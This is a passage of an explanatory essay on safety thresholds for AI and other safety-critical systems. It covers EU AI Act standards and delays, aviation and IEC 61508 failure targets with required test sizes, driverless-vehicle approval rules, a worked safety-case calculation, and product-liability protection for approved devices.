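Fixing the threshold beforehand is better than choosing it after seeing the results, but someone outside the company has to be able to check that this happened. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, the maker carries out the assessment itself. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the Act for relying on self-certification. National authorities can inspect the maker's records later. For some products, such as many medical devices, independent assessors called notified bodies already check compliance before sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital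 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that amended the Act this year, shows that those bodies will also be able to check the AI requirements.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, and the amendments extended this treatment to machinery.

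The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A maker that follows a *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it.

The first standard for the EU AI Act, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers the maker's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its work. Even excellent procedures do not ensure that a company sets a good test threshold. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

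The standard on risk management addresses the problem more directly, but it was still a draft this autumn, when DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited comments in Germany until 11 November. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a chapter on testing and requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Makers therefore get more time from the delay, but no assurance that the standard will set a numerical threshold.

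The plans for accuracy are less clear. *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists a draft on accuracy and robustness that was open for comment until January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary, used that number for a standard on transparency. It listed a separate draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and an international draft for language processing.

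Standards for particular uses could set maximum failure rates, or at least require makers to publish the sample size and an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A single limit for every high-risk system would make no sense, because a wrong loan decision and a missed tumour do different amounts of harm.

### Aviation's target for whole systems

Aircraft regulators derived their threshold, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, from accident records. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.

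The target applies to an event such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever part causes it. Engineers can often show that hardware meets the target by combining failure rates they can measure. If an aircraft has three independent control channels and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation doesn't hold if all three run the same software, because one fault could stop all three at once.

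Regulators accept software largely on evidence about how engineers developed it, rather than requiring a three-billion-hour test to rule this out. Engineers follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. For example, they must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise the individual conditions in each decision in the program. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't measure the software's failure rate.

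Levy and Perl treat aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds, and propose a similar certificate for AI. They overstate what aviation has achieved. Engineers use these thresholds to guide the design of the whole system, but nobody has verified them by testing the software.

They also say that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software followed its specification, which was itself dangerous. This problem is harder with a trained network, because much of its specification is implicit in its training data.

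### Failure-free operation under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, comes closer to connecting approval with a test. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, which limit the probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously. An annex explains how failure-free operation can help show that previously used software meets a level.

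The table applies the rule of three to each level. The lower figure in each range is enough to reach the level, and the higher one supports its strictest limit.

| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands at 95% confidence | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 to 300 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 to 3 million |
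| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 to 3,000 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million to 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million to 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 to 300,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million to 3 billion |

A test as long as the one for the document-reading assistant would be roughly enough to qualify a shutdown system for level 3. For equipment that runs continuously, even level 1 takes more than 34 years of operation without a failure on one machine, or about four months on 100 machines. This operating history counts only if the software and its conditions of use stay the same and someone would have noticed any failure. For new software, makers mostly rely on the development methods that the standard recommends for each level.

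*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) connects these levels to machine learning. A classifier's error rate, weighted by the operational profile, is the same quantity as the standard's probability of failure per demand, provided every wrong answer is a failure of the system. That isn't true of a car that can miss a pedestrian in one image and still brake after the next.

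Bensalem and colleagues also explain why evidence about how software was developed is less persuasive when the software is a neural network. Engineers can reasonably hope that a small, carefully built program has no faults, and good development records support that hope. They can't reasonably hope this of a neural network, because its failures are so easy to find. Approval of a learned component therefore has to depend more on testing, even where the required failure rate is too low for testing to demonstrate.

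### Driverless vehicles

California's requirement of 50,000 test miles would not reliably detect a dangerous car. A car that had injury crashes five times as often as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would still have a 39% chance of driving that far without one.

Staged tests have a similar weakness. A car that responds badly one time in 20 when another car cuts in has a 60% chance of passing ten such tests. An authority can run a few dozen kinds of test on a track, and a maker that knows them in advance can prepare for them.

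The United Nations rules on automated driving adopted in 2026 combine several kinds of evidence. The maker writes a safety case, and assessors examine it. They also audit the maker's safety management, including how it finds hazards, controls software changes and responds to incidents. Tests on tracks and public roads check whether the car behaves as the maker claims. After approval, the maker must monitor its cars and report safety problems to the authorities.

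Each part can catch something the others miss. For example, Waymo's failure to stop for school buses was discovered on the road. Reporting rules can alert a regulator to such a fault before anyone is hurt, and auditors can then investigate why the first repair didn't work, though neither reporting nor audits would measure the rate of fatal crashes.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires a self-driving car to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law, but doesn't put a number on either. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver but harder to test against, because nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers.

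Under the Act, a company takes legal responsibility for how each approved car drives itself. It must keep giving the regulator safety information, and hiding or falsifying that information can be a crime. The government can suspend or withdraw approval, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

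### A test result inside a safety case

A safety case can use a limit from a test as one premise in a longer argument. Suppose a maker wants to show that its car hits a pedestrian who is crossing at night at most once in 100 million miles. Testing this directly would take 300 million miles without such a collision. The maker argues instead from three premises:

1. Records from the planned area show that the car will meet a pedestrian crossing at night at most once per 1,000 miles.
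2. The main braking system fails to stop in time in at most 1 in 1,000 of these encounters. The evidence is 2,995 staged encounters without a failure.
3. When the main system fails, a separate emergency brake also fails at most 1 time in 100. The evidence is 299 staged encounters without a failure, with the main system switched off.

Multiplying the three limits gives a limit of one collision per 100 million miles, based on about 3,300 staged encounters. If the two test limits each hold at 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The first premise adds further uncertainty.

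An assessor should be most suspicious of the third premise. The emergency brake was tested in ordinary encounters with the main system switched off, but on the road it matters only in encounters that the main system gets wrong. If both rely on the same camera, both may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes. If the emergency brake failed in half of the encounters that the main system gets wrong, instead of 1 in 100, the car would hit a pedestrian once in two million miles, 50 times as often as the maker claimed. More staged encounters of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The maker would have to test the emergency brake on cases that the main system gets wrong, or give it a different kind of sensor.

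The argument also needs evidence that staged pedestrians resemble real ones and that the cars on sale run the tested software. Writing all this down lets an assessor challenge each premise separately, but it doesn't make the premises true. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway. That finding is a good reason to have safety cases examined by outsiders who are willing to reject them.

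### Approval and later claims

Approval can protect a maker from some claims in the United States. For medical devices, federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the law blocked the claims about the catheter's design and labelling, because the device had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements and state law gives a remedy for the same breach.

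Not every device the FDA allows on the market gets this protection. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court refused it for a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as similar to an older product, which involves a much less thorough review. IDx-DR reached the market through another route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that route gives any protection.

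The EU's new product liability directive gives makers much less protection. A court considers safety rules when it decides whether a product was defective, but compliance with them is a defence only if the maker proves that the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Since the AI Act lets makers choose their own thresholds, the maker of a medical AI system could rarely argue that the law had forced it to accept a particular failure rate.
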